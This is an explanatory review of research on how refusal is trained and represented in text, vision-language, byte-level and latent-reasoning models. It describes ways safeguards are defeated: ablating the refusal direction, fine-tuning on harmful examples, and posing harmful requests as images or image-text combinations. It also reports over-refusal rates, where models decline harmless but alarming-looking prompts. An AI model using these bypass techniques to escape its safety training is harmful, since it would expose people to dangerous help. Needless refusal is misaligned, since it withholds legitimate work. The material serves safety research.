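# Where safety training resides in multimodal, byte-level and latent-reasoning language models

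## How refusal is trained and measured, and how the newer models differ

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as a request for help with a burglary. Teaching refusal is a central part of safety training, and most of this work began with text. Newer models also take in images and speech, and some experimental ones read raw bytes or do part of their reasoning in internal vectors that never become words. Many of these models are built around an ordinary text model, called the backbone, which usually went through safety training before developers connected the other inputs. Whether refusal learned on text still works when the same request arrives as a photograph or a recording depends on where in the model refusal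 takes place. Researchers understand this best in text-only models.

### From the request to the first word of the answer

Suppose a user asks a model how to break into a house. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, has 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The chat software adds a few tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model then looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, each embedding has 3,840 numbers and passes through 48 layers.

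In each layer, an attention step lets every token position draw in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then processes each position by itself. Both steps add their result to the position's existing vector. This running vector is the internal state, also known as the residual stream, and the model holds one for each token position at each layer. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every entry in the token list, and the software picks one as the first output token. The software then adds that token to the input and runs the computation again to get the next one.

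This sequence contains no separate safety check. If the answer opens with "I cannot", the state at the end of the prompt made those words likely. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the judgement of harm and the decision to refuse separately. According to a summary post with the same title, states at the last token of the user's instruction cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, while states at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers, cluster by whether the model goes on to refuse. When the researchers left out the markers that follow the instruction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. At least in some text models, a good part of the decision seems to form in the few positions just before the answer starts.

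### What safety training changes

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with written refusals, mix the pairs into ordinary instruction data, and train the model to imitate the target answers. For a prompt x and a target answer y, training minimises the sum over tokens of −log π(y_t | x, y_<t), where π is the model's probability for the next target token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites an earlier finding that when refusal pairs make up about 5% of the mix, this is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

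Preference-based methods train a model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several outputs, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to score well with the reward model. *RISA* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization learns directly from pairs of answers and needs no separate reward model. A related method, ORPO, also trains on a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt.

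Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models in three ways: on plain refusals, on refusals preceded by written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and with ORPO. The first number in each cell below is harmful compliance, the percentage of harmful prompts for which an automatic judge found that the model gave real help. The second is over-refusal, the percentage of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that the model declined.

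| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Supervised refusals | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Plain supervised training, which teaches the model to imitate example answers, does badly on both counts. On a harder set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, the supervised Llama model complied 47.8% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the base model. ORPO looks strongest against harmful prompts, but the comparison is not quite fair to the other methods because the training data differed. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so it was trained on a separate set of 11,179 prompts, while the supervised methods used 20,000, four-fifths of them harmless.

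In the same experiment, each training method left the model with a somewhat different internal signature of refusal. The signature from training on reasoning differed most from the other two in all three models. So even among text models, where safety training ends up depends partly on the training method.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how far into an answer safety training reaches. They compared the predictions of chat models and their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that these differed mostly over the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the experimenters supplied "I apologize, but I cannot" as its opening words, it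 mostly continued the refusal, and the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1%.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data, because nobody writes example answers that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the answers the model itself produces, and once those reliably open with a refusal, the later tokens rarely receive a penalty. The resulting protection is easy to undo. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Those models are old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as an established fact about current ones. If most of the protection lies in the choice of the first few words, it depends heavily on the model's state when it chooses them, and an image can change that state.

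### Why researchers count refusals

Refusal is the usual measure because it is easy to count. A researcher can search answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", or have another model label each answer as a refusal or not. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses both a phrase search and a separate safety classifier, since an answer can lack every stock phrase and still contain nothing harmful. Careful studies also report over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that declines everything scores perfectly on harmful ones.

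Even together, the two rates measure only part of safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of o3, a model with refusal training. It fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting pyrotechnics, then refused a slightly more sinister version that asked for the same information. The model had learned to react to apparent intent. The paper's replacement for refusal training, used in GPT-5, gives each answer a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them, so a dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is. A partial answer that stays within the rules can score well, but a measure that only counts refusals would miss it or count it as compliance.

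Image inputs also make refusal harder to measure, because a model may refuse without having understood the input. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) therefore judges separately whether the answer shows recognition of the specific hazard and whether it withholds help. A model can recognise the danger and help anyway ("informed compliance"), or decline with no sign of knowing why ("blind refusal"). Blind refusals can make a damaged model look safe. A refusal rate from text-only tests also may not carry over to a system that accepts images. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attaching an image with no content weakened refusal.

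### The refusal direction

Counting refusals does not show what produces them. In the most influential account of the mechanism, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction in the internal state that controls refusal. Erasing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

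The recipe is short. Choose a layer and a token position near the end of the prompt, and record the internal state h for many requests. Then subtract one average from another:

r = (mean of h over refused requests) − (mean of h over answered requests)

and divide r by its own length, so that it has length 1. The score of any state along the direction is the dot product h·r. Ablation removes the direction from a state:

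h' = h − (h·r)r

and steering adds a chosen amount k of it:

h' = h + kr

A positive k pushes towards refusal and a negative k away from it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses these definitions, taking states at the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and at the fifth from last for Llama-3.1-8B. In the original method, Arditi and colleagues instead subtracted the mean over harmless requests from the mean over harmful ones, and steered with the difference vector at its natural length. The two contrasts are nearly the same for a text model that refuses almost everything harmful. They could differ more for a model that answers many harmful requests when they arrive as pictures, so comparing studies requires knowing which contrast each one used.

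A toy model with only two numbers in its state shows how the pieces fit. Suppose refused requests average (1.6, 1.2) and answered ones average (0.4, −0.4). The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, so r = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the first coordinate registers harm, and that the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 1.5. (Real models have no such clean threshold. Later layers turn the state into words by a more complicated route.)

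A harmful text request has state (2, 1) and a score of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, so the model refuses. The same request as an image has state (2, −0.5) and a score of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the model answers, even though the first coordinate is still 2 and marks the request as harmful. Steering with k = 1 moves the image state to (2.6, 0.3) and raises its score to 1.8, so the model refuses. Ablating r from the text state leaves (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0, so the model no longer refuses. Ablation also lowers the harm coordinate from 2 to 0.8, because r points partly in that direction, and real interventions can have similar side effects.

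Studies of multimodal safety often conflate three kinds of finding, all of which appear in this example. The first is that harm can be detected from a model's internal states. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those states. In the toy model, a probe on the first coordinate would flag both the text and the image. Probes also work well on real models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a linear probe can separate harmful from harmless content using the states at the markers that open the assistant's turn. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

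Testing whether refusal depends on a direction requires an intervention such as ablation or steering, because the question is causal. Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the internal judgement of harm in place, as in the toy image case. A commenter on the post pointed out that "No" is a reply and so not really a refusal, and the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by bringing out refusal words.

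A third question is how the model behaves in practice, which can be measured only by counting its answers. In the toy model, the probe succeeds and the direction has a causal effect, but the model still answers when given the harmful image.

Later work has narrowed the single-direction finding without overturning it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. On Gemma-2-9B, many of the directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical). Steering along any of them still had much the same effect, increasing both refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal. Ablation was more selective. Removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse,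 but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of prompts in categories unrelated to safety.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably, and counted an intervention as successful only if the output stayed coherent. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful text requests in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Even five were too few to control refusal in general, such as when an instruction tells the model to turn down every request, so a single direction does not explain refusal as a whole.

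### Five ways of departing from the standard model

The newer designs change different parts of the path from characters to first word. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a common blueprint that most multimodal models today follow. An encoder trained on images or sound turns the input into a series of vectors, a small connector maps those vectors to the width of the backbone's embeddings, and the backbone treats them much like text tokens. In the controlled experiments in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a 27-layer encoder of about 0.4 billion parameters, modelled on the one in the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 patches, and the connector is a single linear map. A system of this kind that builds on an existing text backbone is an adapter-based model; Molmo 2, from the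 Allen Institute for AI, is a current example. An adapter-based model keeps the backbone's refusal machinery, but the backbone's safety training may never have included a vector that came through the connector.

In an early-fusion model, images and text enter one shared network from the first layer, and developers pretrain that network on both together. The clearest current example is the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which Google DeepMind trained from scratch with no image or audio encoder. One matrix multiplication turns each 48 × 48 pixel patch into an embedding, and another does the same for each 40-millisecond slice of sound. The other Gemma 4 models use frozen encoders, though Google calls the whole family natively multimodal. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also counts encoder-based models such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5 as native. Usage of the term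 varies, and here it means only that training covered several kinds of input from the start of pretraining, with or without a separate encoder.

Byte-level models read the raw bytes in which computers store text instead of using a fixed list of word pieces, so their vocabulary shrinks to the 256 possible byte values. The model sees every character but has to process much longer sequences, a trade-off that *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) measures with a pair of closely matched models. Some designs, such as the one in *Byte Language Models* (2026), keep every byte separate through the whole network. Others, such as the Bolmo model that *Bolmo* (2025) introduces, group the bytes into patches inside the model. This matters for safety because a harmful word that used to arrive as one familiar token now arrives as a string of letters that the model has to assemble.

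A looped model reads ordinary tokens but gains depth by applying one block of layers several times per token, so it can compute for longer without more parameters. *Byte Language Models* cites LoopFormer as a recent example, and Ouro, a family of looped models that ByteDance and academic partners released in 2025, is among the largest openly available. Researchers studying refusal in standard models identify a direction by its layer, such as layer 16. In a looped model, the same layer produces a state on every pass, and a direction found on one pass may not have the same effect on another.

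Continuous-thought models depart furthest from readable text. A standard reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps as tokens and reads them back. In Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced at Meta in 2024 and which remains the standard reference, the model instead feeds its last internal state, a vector, directly back in as the next input, in place of a word. It can produce several of these continuous thoughts in a row before returning to ordinary text. This is the clearest form of latent reasoning, in which intermediate computation stays in internal vectors. Looped models are a milder form, since they do the extra computation between one word and the next.

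### Three claims inside one assumption

Much safety work on these systems assumes that inputs of every kind meet in one internal representation, so safety behaviour attached there covers them all. This is the shared-representation assumption, and some researchers call the meeting point a chokepoint. The assumption is attractive because developers could then train refusal once, on text, where data is plentiful. But it combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

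One assumption is that inputs with the same meaning reach the same state. The toy model violates it, since the text lands at (2, 1) and the image at (2, −0.5). Early fusion does not guarantee it either, because a network that processes every type of input from the first layer may still represent each type differently there. When Harwath and colleagues changed the text and pictures surrounding a recording, Gemma 4 12B's internal states for the sound barely changed until about layer 12 of 48, and images behaved similarly. They also processed text, image and sound separately through the early layers and joined them only afterwards, and the model answered questions about the combination just as well. In effect, the early layers had become encoders. If inputs with the same meaning do reach the same state, they do so in later layers, and these tests do not show whether a harmful picture and its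 description ever do.

It may be enough for safety that one mechanism produces refusal for every kind of input, even if the states differ. The evidence for this is mixed. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that, without steering, current models refused unsafe image content at rates between 0.2% (Molmo 2) and 22.9% (Qwen3.5). Steering with refusal directions found in text raised refusal by between 25.1 percentage points (Gemma 3) and 67.9 (Molmo 2). So the text mechanism can act on images, but images do not ordinarily activate it. The method first re-centres the states to remove differences that come from the type of input and are unrelated to safety. Without that step, Molmo 2 also refused nearly all the safe inputs. In the toy model, this would correspond to an offset of (0, −1.5) shared by every image, whatever its content. Once the offset is corrected,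 the old direction works again. This result shows what steering can cause, but not that the models use the same mechanism without it. Their behaviour suggests they often do not. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that nine of ten models refused less than 26% of the time when harmful images were paired with harmless questions.

The remaining claim is that intermediate reasoning passes through readable words. Some current safety training relies on this. Yuan and colleagues describe a method in which a model first reasons in text about a harmful request while shown the written safety policy, and developers then train it to reproduce that reasoning without the policy. The refusal therefore follows written reasoning, which seems to affect how the refusal works. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that written reasoning disrupts the simple steering that controls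 refusal in ordinary chat models, based on experiments that kept the model's original reasoning, had the model rewrite it under steering, or removed it. A continuous-thought model has no written reasoning to imitate or remove. The claim about readable reasoning can hold fully for adapter-based and byte-level models even when the other two claims fail, whereas a continuous-thought model that only ever sees text can fail this claim and satisfy the other two.

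## Image adapters: text refusal survives, but harmful images often fail to trigger it

Adapter-based models are a good first test of the shared-representation assumption, because researchers can run the same text backbone with and without an image. When such a model refuses a written request but answers the same request as a picture, training on images may have damaged the backbone's refusal mechanism, or the mechanism may be intact but the picture may not trigger it. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the second explanation, at least for harm that can be expressed in words. Damage does occur in models whose backbones developers retrained, and neither explanation works well when the harm comes only from combining a picture with a sentence.

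### How an image enters the backbone

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that many safety studies still use, is a simple version of the usual encoder-and-connector design. Its encoder turns a 336 × 336 pixel image into 576 vectors, which pass through a two-layer connector and enter the prompt alongside the words.

Developers train such a model in two stages, as Yang, Stice and colleagues describe in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025). They begin by freezing the encoder and the backbone, and adjust only the connector's weights W on captioned pictures, to minimise

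−log P(caption | f_W(H))

where H is the encoder's output, f_W is the connector and P is the probability that the backbone gives to the caption. Afterwards they train on questions and answers about images, and this time they usually update the backbone as well.

The caption objective rewards any image vectors that lead the backbone to write the right caption, even if the vectors for a picture of a burglary are far from those for a sentence about burglary. Yang and colleagues found that image vectors in LLaVA-1.5 were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other.

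Llama-3.2-Vision works differently. Meta kept the image vectors out of the token sequence and inserted extra layers into an existing text model, which brought the total from 32 to 40. In these cross-attention layers, each text position compares its own state h with every image vector v_i, turns the similarities into weights a_i that sum to 1, and adds a weighted mix of image information to its state:

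h' = h + Σ a_i · V(v_i)

where V is a learned map. The picture has no positions of its own in the backbone, so it can act only by changing the states of the words. Meta also kept the text model's own weights fixed while it trained the new layers, and without a picture the system runs as the original text model. This makes Llama-3.2-Vision a useful control for the damage explanation.

### The same requests in words and in pictures

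*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 972 paired requests from eight harm categories of MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that gives each request once as text alone and once as a picture with accompanying text. In the picture version, the text is harmless by itself. For example, it might ask how to carry out "an activity" that only the image identifies as installing hidden cameras in private spaces.

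The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused. For the open models, it also gives the percentage for which the model's internal state lay past a refusal boundary, a measure explained below.

| Model | Refused, text | Refused, picture | Past boundary, text | Past boundary, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.56 | 0.62 | 31.89 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.35 | 4.01 | 31.79 | 0.01 |
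| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.00 | 49.79 | 91.56 | 42.59 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 76.23 | 49.28 | 88.99 | 51.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | – | – |

Refusal fell by 31.61 percentage points on average in the four open models, by 26.02 points in GPT-5.4-mini and by 22.12 in Gemini-3-Flash. The architectures of the two closed models are not public, so their results show that the behaviour is widespread but cannot be tied to adapters.

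The picture versions may be vaguer, causing the models to miss the harmful point. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash whether both versions of each request had the same intent, and the judges answered yes for 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs. This check is weaker than it looks because the judges' instructions mention only "the text part" of the picture version, and that part often doesn't name the activity.

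The other check is more convincing. GPT-5.4-mini compared answers that the models gave instead of refusing with the original written requests. Between 83.05% (LLaVA-1.5) and 97.67% (Qwen2.5-VL) of these answers addressed the request at least in part, which would be very unlikely if the models had misunderstood the pictures. However, most of LLaVA-NeXT's answers were only partial. The percentages also seem to come from a sample, because the 1.16% of off-topic answers for Qwen2.5-VL cannot be a share of the roughly 488 requests it failed to refuse. Many of the pictures contain the key phrase as printed text, so the benchmark partly tests how models handle text inside images, which is a separate problem.

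### A text-derived direction that works on pictures

To find out why refusal fell, Zhang and colleagues looked for a refusal direction using text alone. They compared the last-token states of harmful text requests that the model had refused with those of harmless text requests, and chose the layer where the two groups differed most, which was layer 23 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL. They then took the usual difference between the two groups' averages and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction d. Their "safety subspace" has one dimension, the main axis along which refused and harmless requests differ, so in practice the analysis measures how far a state lies along that line.

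The refusal boundary is the distance that a harmless input has to move along d before the model refuses it. The researchers took 20 harmless inputs, added k·d to the state of each, and searched for the smallest k that turned an answer into a refusal. The median of these values is the boundary τ. They estimated it separately for text and for pictures, because the required distance differs. A picture input with state e then has the position

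s = (e − μ)·d

where μ is the average state of harmless picture inputs, and it counts as past the boundary when s is greater than τ.

Although d came only from text, it also affects how the models respond to pictures. The researchers gave each model 50 harmless picture inputs and moved its states by τ along d, towards refusal. The models then refused 68% to 92% of these requests. Moving the states the same distance in the opposite direction produced refusal rates of 0 to 8%, and moving them at right angles to d produced rates of 0 to 18%.

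Some of this success was built in, since τ is defined as a distance that makes about half of harmless image inputs trigger a refusal. But in the controls, disturbing the state in other ways rarely produces refusals, whereas moving it along the text-derived direction does so reliably, even with an image present. This is causal evidence that the backbone can still turn that direction into a refusal.

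Without intervention, most harmful images fall short of the boundary (right-hand columns of the table), like the harmful image in the toy model. Across the four models, the share of requests past the boundary follows the refusal rate fairly closely. But these are overall rates, so they do not establish that the requests past the boundary are the ones each model refused.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that harmful images lie on the wrong side of a boundary derived from text, which is slightly more than their method supports. They took the direction from text but measured the boundary for images using images. Text and images therefore share a direction but not a threshold, which is weaker than sharing a chokepoint where one test works for every input.

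### Moving harmful pictures across

If the machinery is intact, it should be possible to restore refusal with little new training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 200 of the pairs with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices in place of the full weights. Writing δ = s − τ for the distance past the boundary, their safety loss for a harmful picture input is

0.5 · log(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 · max(0, δ)²

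The logarithm is large while the input falls short of the boundary, and the squared term discourages training from pushing the input far past it. A separate loss keeps the states of harmless image inputs where they were.

The repaired models refused an average of 99.81% of 772 held-out harmful requests. Scores on two general image benchmarks fell by about 1.1% and 1.6%, and refusal of harmless image inputs stayed below 4%. Average refusal also rose from 23.75% to 75.00% on SaLAD, a benchmark of everyday hazards that was not used in the training.

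Without the repair, LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.39% of the held-out requests, compared with 0.62% of the full set in the earlier test. The paper does not explain the difference, so the baseline is less clear than the final result, but the improvement is large on either figure.

A bigger concern is that the judge was told to count an answer as a refusal even if it only describes the image. In the published examples, the repaired LLaVA-NeXT responds to harmful requests this way, for instance by describing a security camera on a wall without declining anything. Such an answer withholds help, but it is closer to a blind refusal than to a sign that text safety training is working again.

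One of the comparison methods may be better evidence of where refusal resides than the repair itself. It kept the encoder and backbone frozen and trained only the connector, on the same 200 pairs, to produce refusals for harmful pictures. Average refusal rose from 38.08% to 70.75%. So a backbone trained to refuse text can already refuse many of these pictures if the connector converts them into suitable vectors. However, the score on one general benchmark fell by about 10%, far more than with the full repair.

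### When every image leans towards refusal

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* describes a shift that at first seems to contradict this one, because its evidence places images too far towards refusal rather than too far from it. Its researchers derived refusal directions from 100 harmful text prompts (keeping those the model refused) and 100 ordinary ones, then examined the states that 100 safe and 100 unsafe images produced in Gemma 3 4B. Both groups of images projected strongly onto the refusal direction, regardless of their content.

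The re-centring step that corrects this needs no harmful images. The researchers fed in 128 randomly coloured images with no content, averaged the resulting states and subtracted that average from every image state. This moved the states of unsafe images towards those of refused text requests, and the states of safe images towards those of accepted requests. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128. This part of the study concerns what information can be read from the states. Once the shared component is gone, a direction learned from text separates safe images from unsafe ones.

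The steering method built on this, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering or MARS, adds a causal test. With μ₀ for the neutral mean and r for the refusal direction, it computes

c = (h − μ₀)·r

and leaves the state alone if c is zero or negative. If c is positive, it pushes the state further towards refusal, by a distance that depends on how close the state lies to the average refused or accepted text request. It does this only for the first token of the answer.

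Without the subtraction, InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9% of safe images, up from 10.3%. In Gemma 3, removing it raised over-refusal only to 4.0%, but reduced refusal of unsafe images from 43.3% to 26.4% and accuracy on a set of image-reasoning questions from 26.6% to 17.2%.

The text-derived directions also worked on video, where harmless questions accompanied unsafe clips. MARS raised refusal from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. Even in LLaVA-1.5 13B, which had refused just 33 of the 100 harmful text prompts, the refusal rate for unsafe images rose by 28.1 points. But MARS also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a university-level image benchmark from 50.8% to 38.2%.

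The image test measured refusal by counting stock refusal phrases in models' responses to captioning prompts. Refusal rates before steering were very low, but not every missing refusal was a failure, because describing an unsafe picture is not always harmful.

Both accounts of the shift can be right because they use different baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmless text lies at 0 along a single refusal direction, harmful text at 10 and the text refusal boundary at 8. If any picture adds 12 and harmful content in it adds only 3 more, harmless pictures lie at 12 and harmful ones at 15. Measured against text, every picture is well past the refusal boundary, as in Gemma 3. Subtracting a neutral mean of 12 leaves 0 and 3, which distinguishes the two groups. Zhang and colleagues measure from the average harmless picture, so they would also place the harmful picture at 3, well short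 of a picture boundary of, say, 8.

In this example, a model could have the offset common to all pictures without the smaller gap between harmless and harmful ones, or the gap without the offset. Subtracting a mean removes the offset but does not widen the gap. That would explain why MARS has to amplify what remains after the subtraction, and why Zhang and colleagues had to use training to move the states.

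The example also implies that Gemma 3's later layers must respond to where a state lies relative to other image inputs, or to parts of the state that this direction leaves out. If they applied one fixed threshold to the raw score, the model would refuse almost every photograph, and it does not.

It is still unclear whether real models behave like the example, because the two studies barely overlap. Both tested LLaVA-1.5, but in different sizes, and they had no other model in common. MARS intervened at layer 22 or 23 in three of its five main models and at layers 25 and 26 in the others, while the repair acted at layers 23 to 30 in models of different depths. One study's prompts asked for captions, and the other's asked for help with harmful activities. Measuring raw and centred positions in one model, at one layer and on the same requests, would settle the question with fairly little work.

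### Does vision training damage the backbone?

The older explanation is that vision training makes a model lose its ability to refuse. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-Chat 7B on LLaVA data with unsafe text and images filtered out. The share of harmful answers to harmful text-only requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, so the loss of refusals did not depend on harmful training examples. With images, the model gave harmful answers 96.2% of the time.

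Part of what the model lost was general caution. It refused 68.0% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions before the training and 19.6% afterwards, which most users would welcome. Its scores on other text tasks barely changed.

Lee and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the model. Earlier work had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognising harmful requests. In these layers, the similarity between the states of the original and the adapted model fell to about 0.5 (1 would mean no change in direction). Later layers changed even more, but freezing them during the vision training did not prevent the loss of safety. Freezing layers 6 to 14 helped, mostly on text and only modestly on images, so damage to those layers accounts for some of the lost text refusal and much less of the failure on images.

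Llama-3.2-Vision is the strongest evidence that damage to the language model doesn't fully explain the missed refusals. Its text weights never changed, yet its refusal rate fell by 26.95 points when requests were given as images. LLaVA-1.5's backbone was retrained, but the model still refused 85.96% and 94.81% of the requests in two other sets of harmful text that Zhang and colleagues used. LLaVA-1.5's low refusal rate on the text half of MM-SafetyBench therefore seems to depend a good deal on the kind of request.

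Training experiments support the same conclusion. When Lee and colleagues mixed safety examples with images into the vision training, harmful answers to image requests fell from 96.2% to 3.1%, but harmful answers to text requests fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%. Preference training on text alone helped more with text than with images in a related model, Tulu-2-VL, where harmful answers fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text and from 95.4% to 90.8% on images. If text and images triggered refusal by the same route, safety training on either should have helped the other more. These results could reflect either a shared refusal mechanism reached by separate routes or two partly separate mechanisms.

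Further fine-tuning can still weaken refusal in a repaired model. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their repaired models on 1,000 ordinary image instructions, average refusal fell to 83.00%. In the same test, models with standard safety fine-tuning had a refusal rate of 44.25%.

Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the modality gap, a separation between image and text vectors that opens earlier, while only the connector is training. The backbone is frozen at that stage, so damage to it cannot have caused the gap. Across a handful of models, a measure of the gap correlated with unsafe answers at 0.71, and the gap's size before fine-tuning correlated with its size afterward at 0.93. These correlations are weak evidence because the models are so few and several are closely related, but the paper also reports an intervention, which is better evidence.

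A penalty added to the connector's training pulled image vectors towards the vectors of the caption's words. In LLaVA-1.5, this reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 50.4% to 44.8%. The text-only backbone's rate was 12.4%, so the penalty removed about 15% of the excess. It helped most when harmful text was paired with matching photographs (68.3% to 52.0%) and had almost no effect on harmful requests rendered as text in an image (59.0% to 58.8%). Applying the penalty to deeper layers gave worse results than applying it at the input.

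So the gap causes some of the problem, but this way of narrowing it is imprecise. The penalty moves every image vector towards every word in its caption, whatever the picture shows, and does nothing specific to preserve the difference between harmful and harmless requests that refusal depends on. An image can move much closer to text overall and still be in the wrong position along the refusal direction.

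### Harm that neither the words nor the picture contains

The repairs described so far are meant for a model that recognizes a harmful request but fails to refuse it. Models often don't recognize the harm when it comes from the combination of an image and text. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call this loss of safety cross-modal safety drift. For example, a question about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item" is harmless until the image shows a firearm. Sometimes the image is also harmless on its own. How to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands is an ordinary question, unless the photograph suggests that she may not have the use of both.

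In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B gave safe responses to 98.3% of requests with explicitly harmful text, but to only 53.3% of those where the hazard appeared in the image. The researchers read 200 of its failures. In 37%, the answer ignored the risky part of the picture, and in the other 63%, it addressed that part but didn't indicate that it was dangerous. In the firearm example, the model correctly named the object and then gave general advice about replacing its components.

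Those answers suggest that recognizing a hazard doesn't reliably trigger refusal, and measurements of internal states fit this. Xiao and colleagues paired the same unsafe image with two wordings of the same request, one openly harmful and one innocent. The resulting internal states were similar on an axis for general meaning but far apart on the refusal axis. So refusal seems to depend heavily on explicit words, even when the picture already shows the hazard.

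The researchers also measured attention in the layers where adding a refusal direction has the strongest effect. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention on text tokens, while harmful image regions received 2.98% of the attention on image tokens. These percentages are hard to compare directly because images usually have many more tokens to spread attention over. They may help explain why models overlook visual hazards, but high attention to a token doesn't prove that it influences the answer, so the causal evidence has to come from steering.

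Xiao and colleagues took the average state of harmful text requests that the model had refused and subtracted the average state of combined requests that it had wrongly answered. Adding this difference to the failed cases made refusal more likely. At most layers, it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. But at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma 3 12B, the effect was much larger for risky requests than for harmless ones. Both layers come just before those where refusal is easiest to induce directly.

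The researchers interpret this earlier signal as a kind of safety awareness that leads the model to look for risk. The selectivity supports their view, but a direction that partly corrects for differences between the two sets of inputs might be similarly selective.

They then refined the direction with 300 harmful image-text examples and 217 harmless ones, keeping the model frozen. On SIUO, a benchmark where text and image are each harmless alone, unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 46.70% to 19.76%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.18% to 69.88%, so the model was not just refusing more often. This is good evidence that steering can improve how a frozen model handles harm that arises from combining text and image, but weaker evidence that the improvement comes from text refusal, because the refinement used harmful images and MARS did not.

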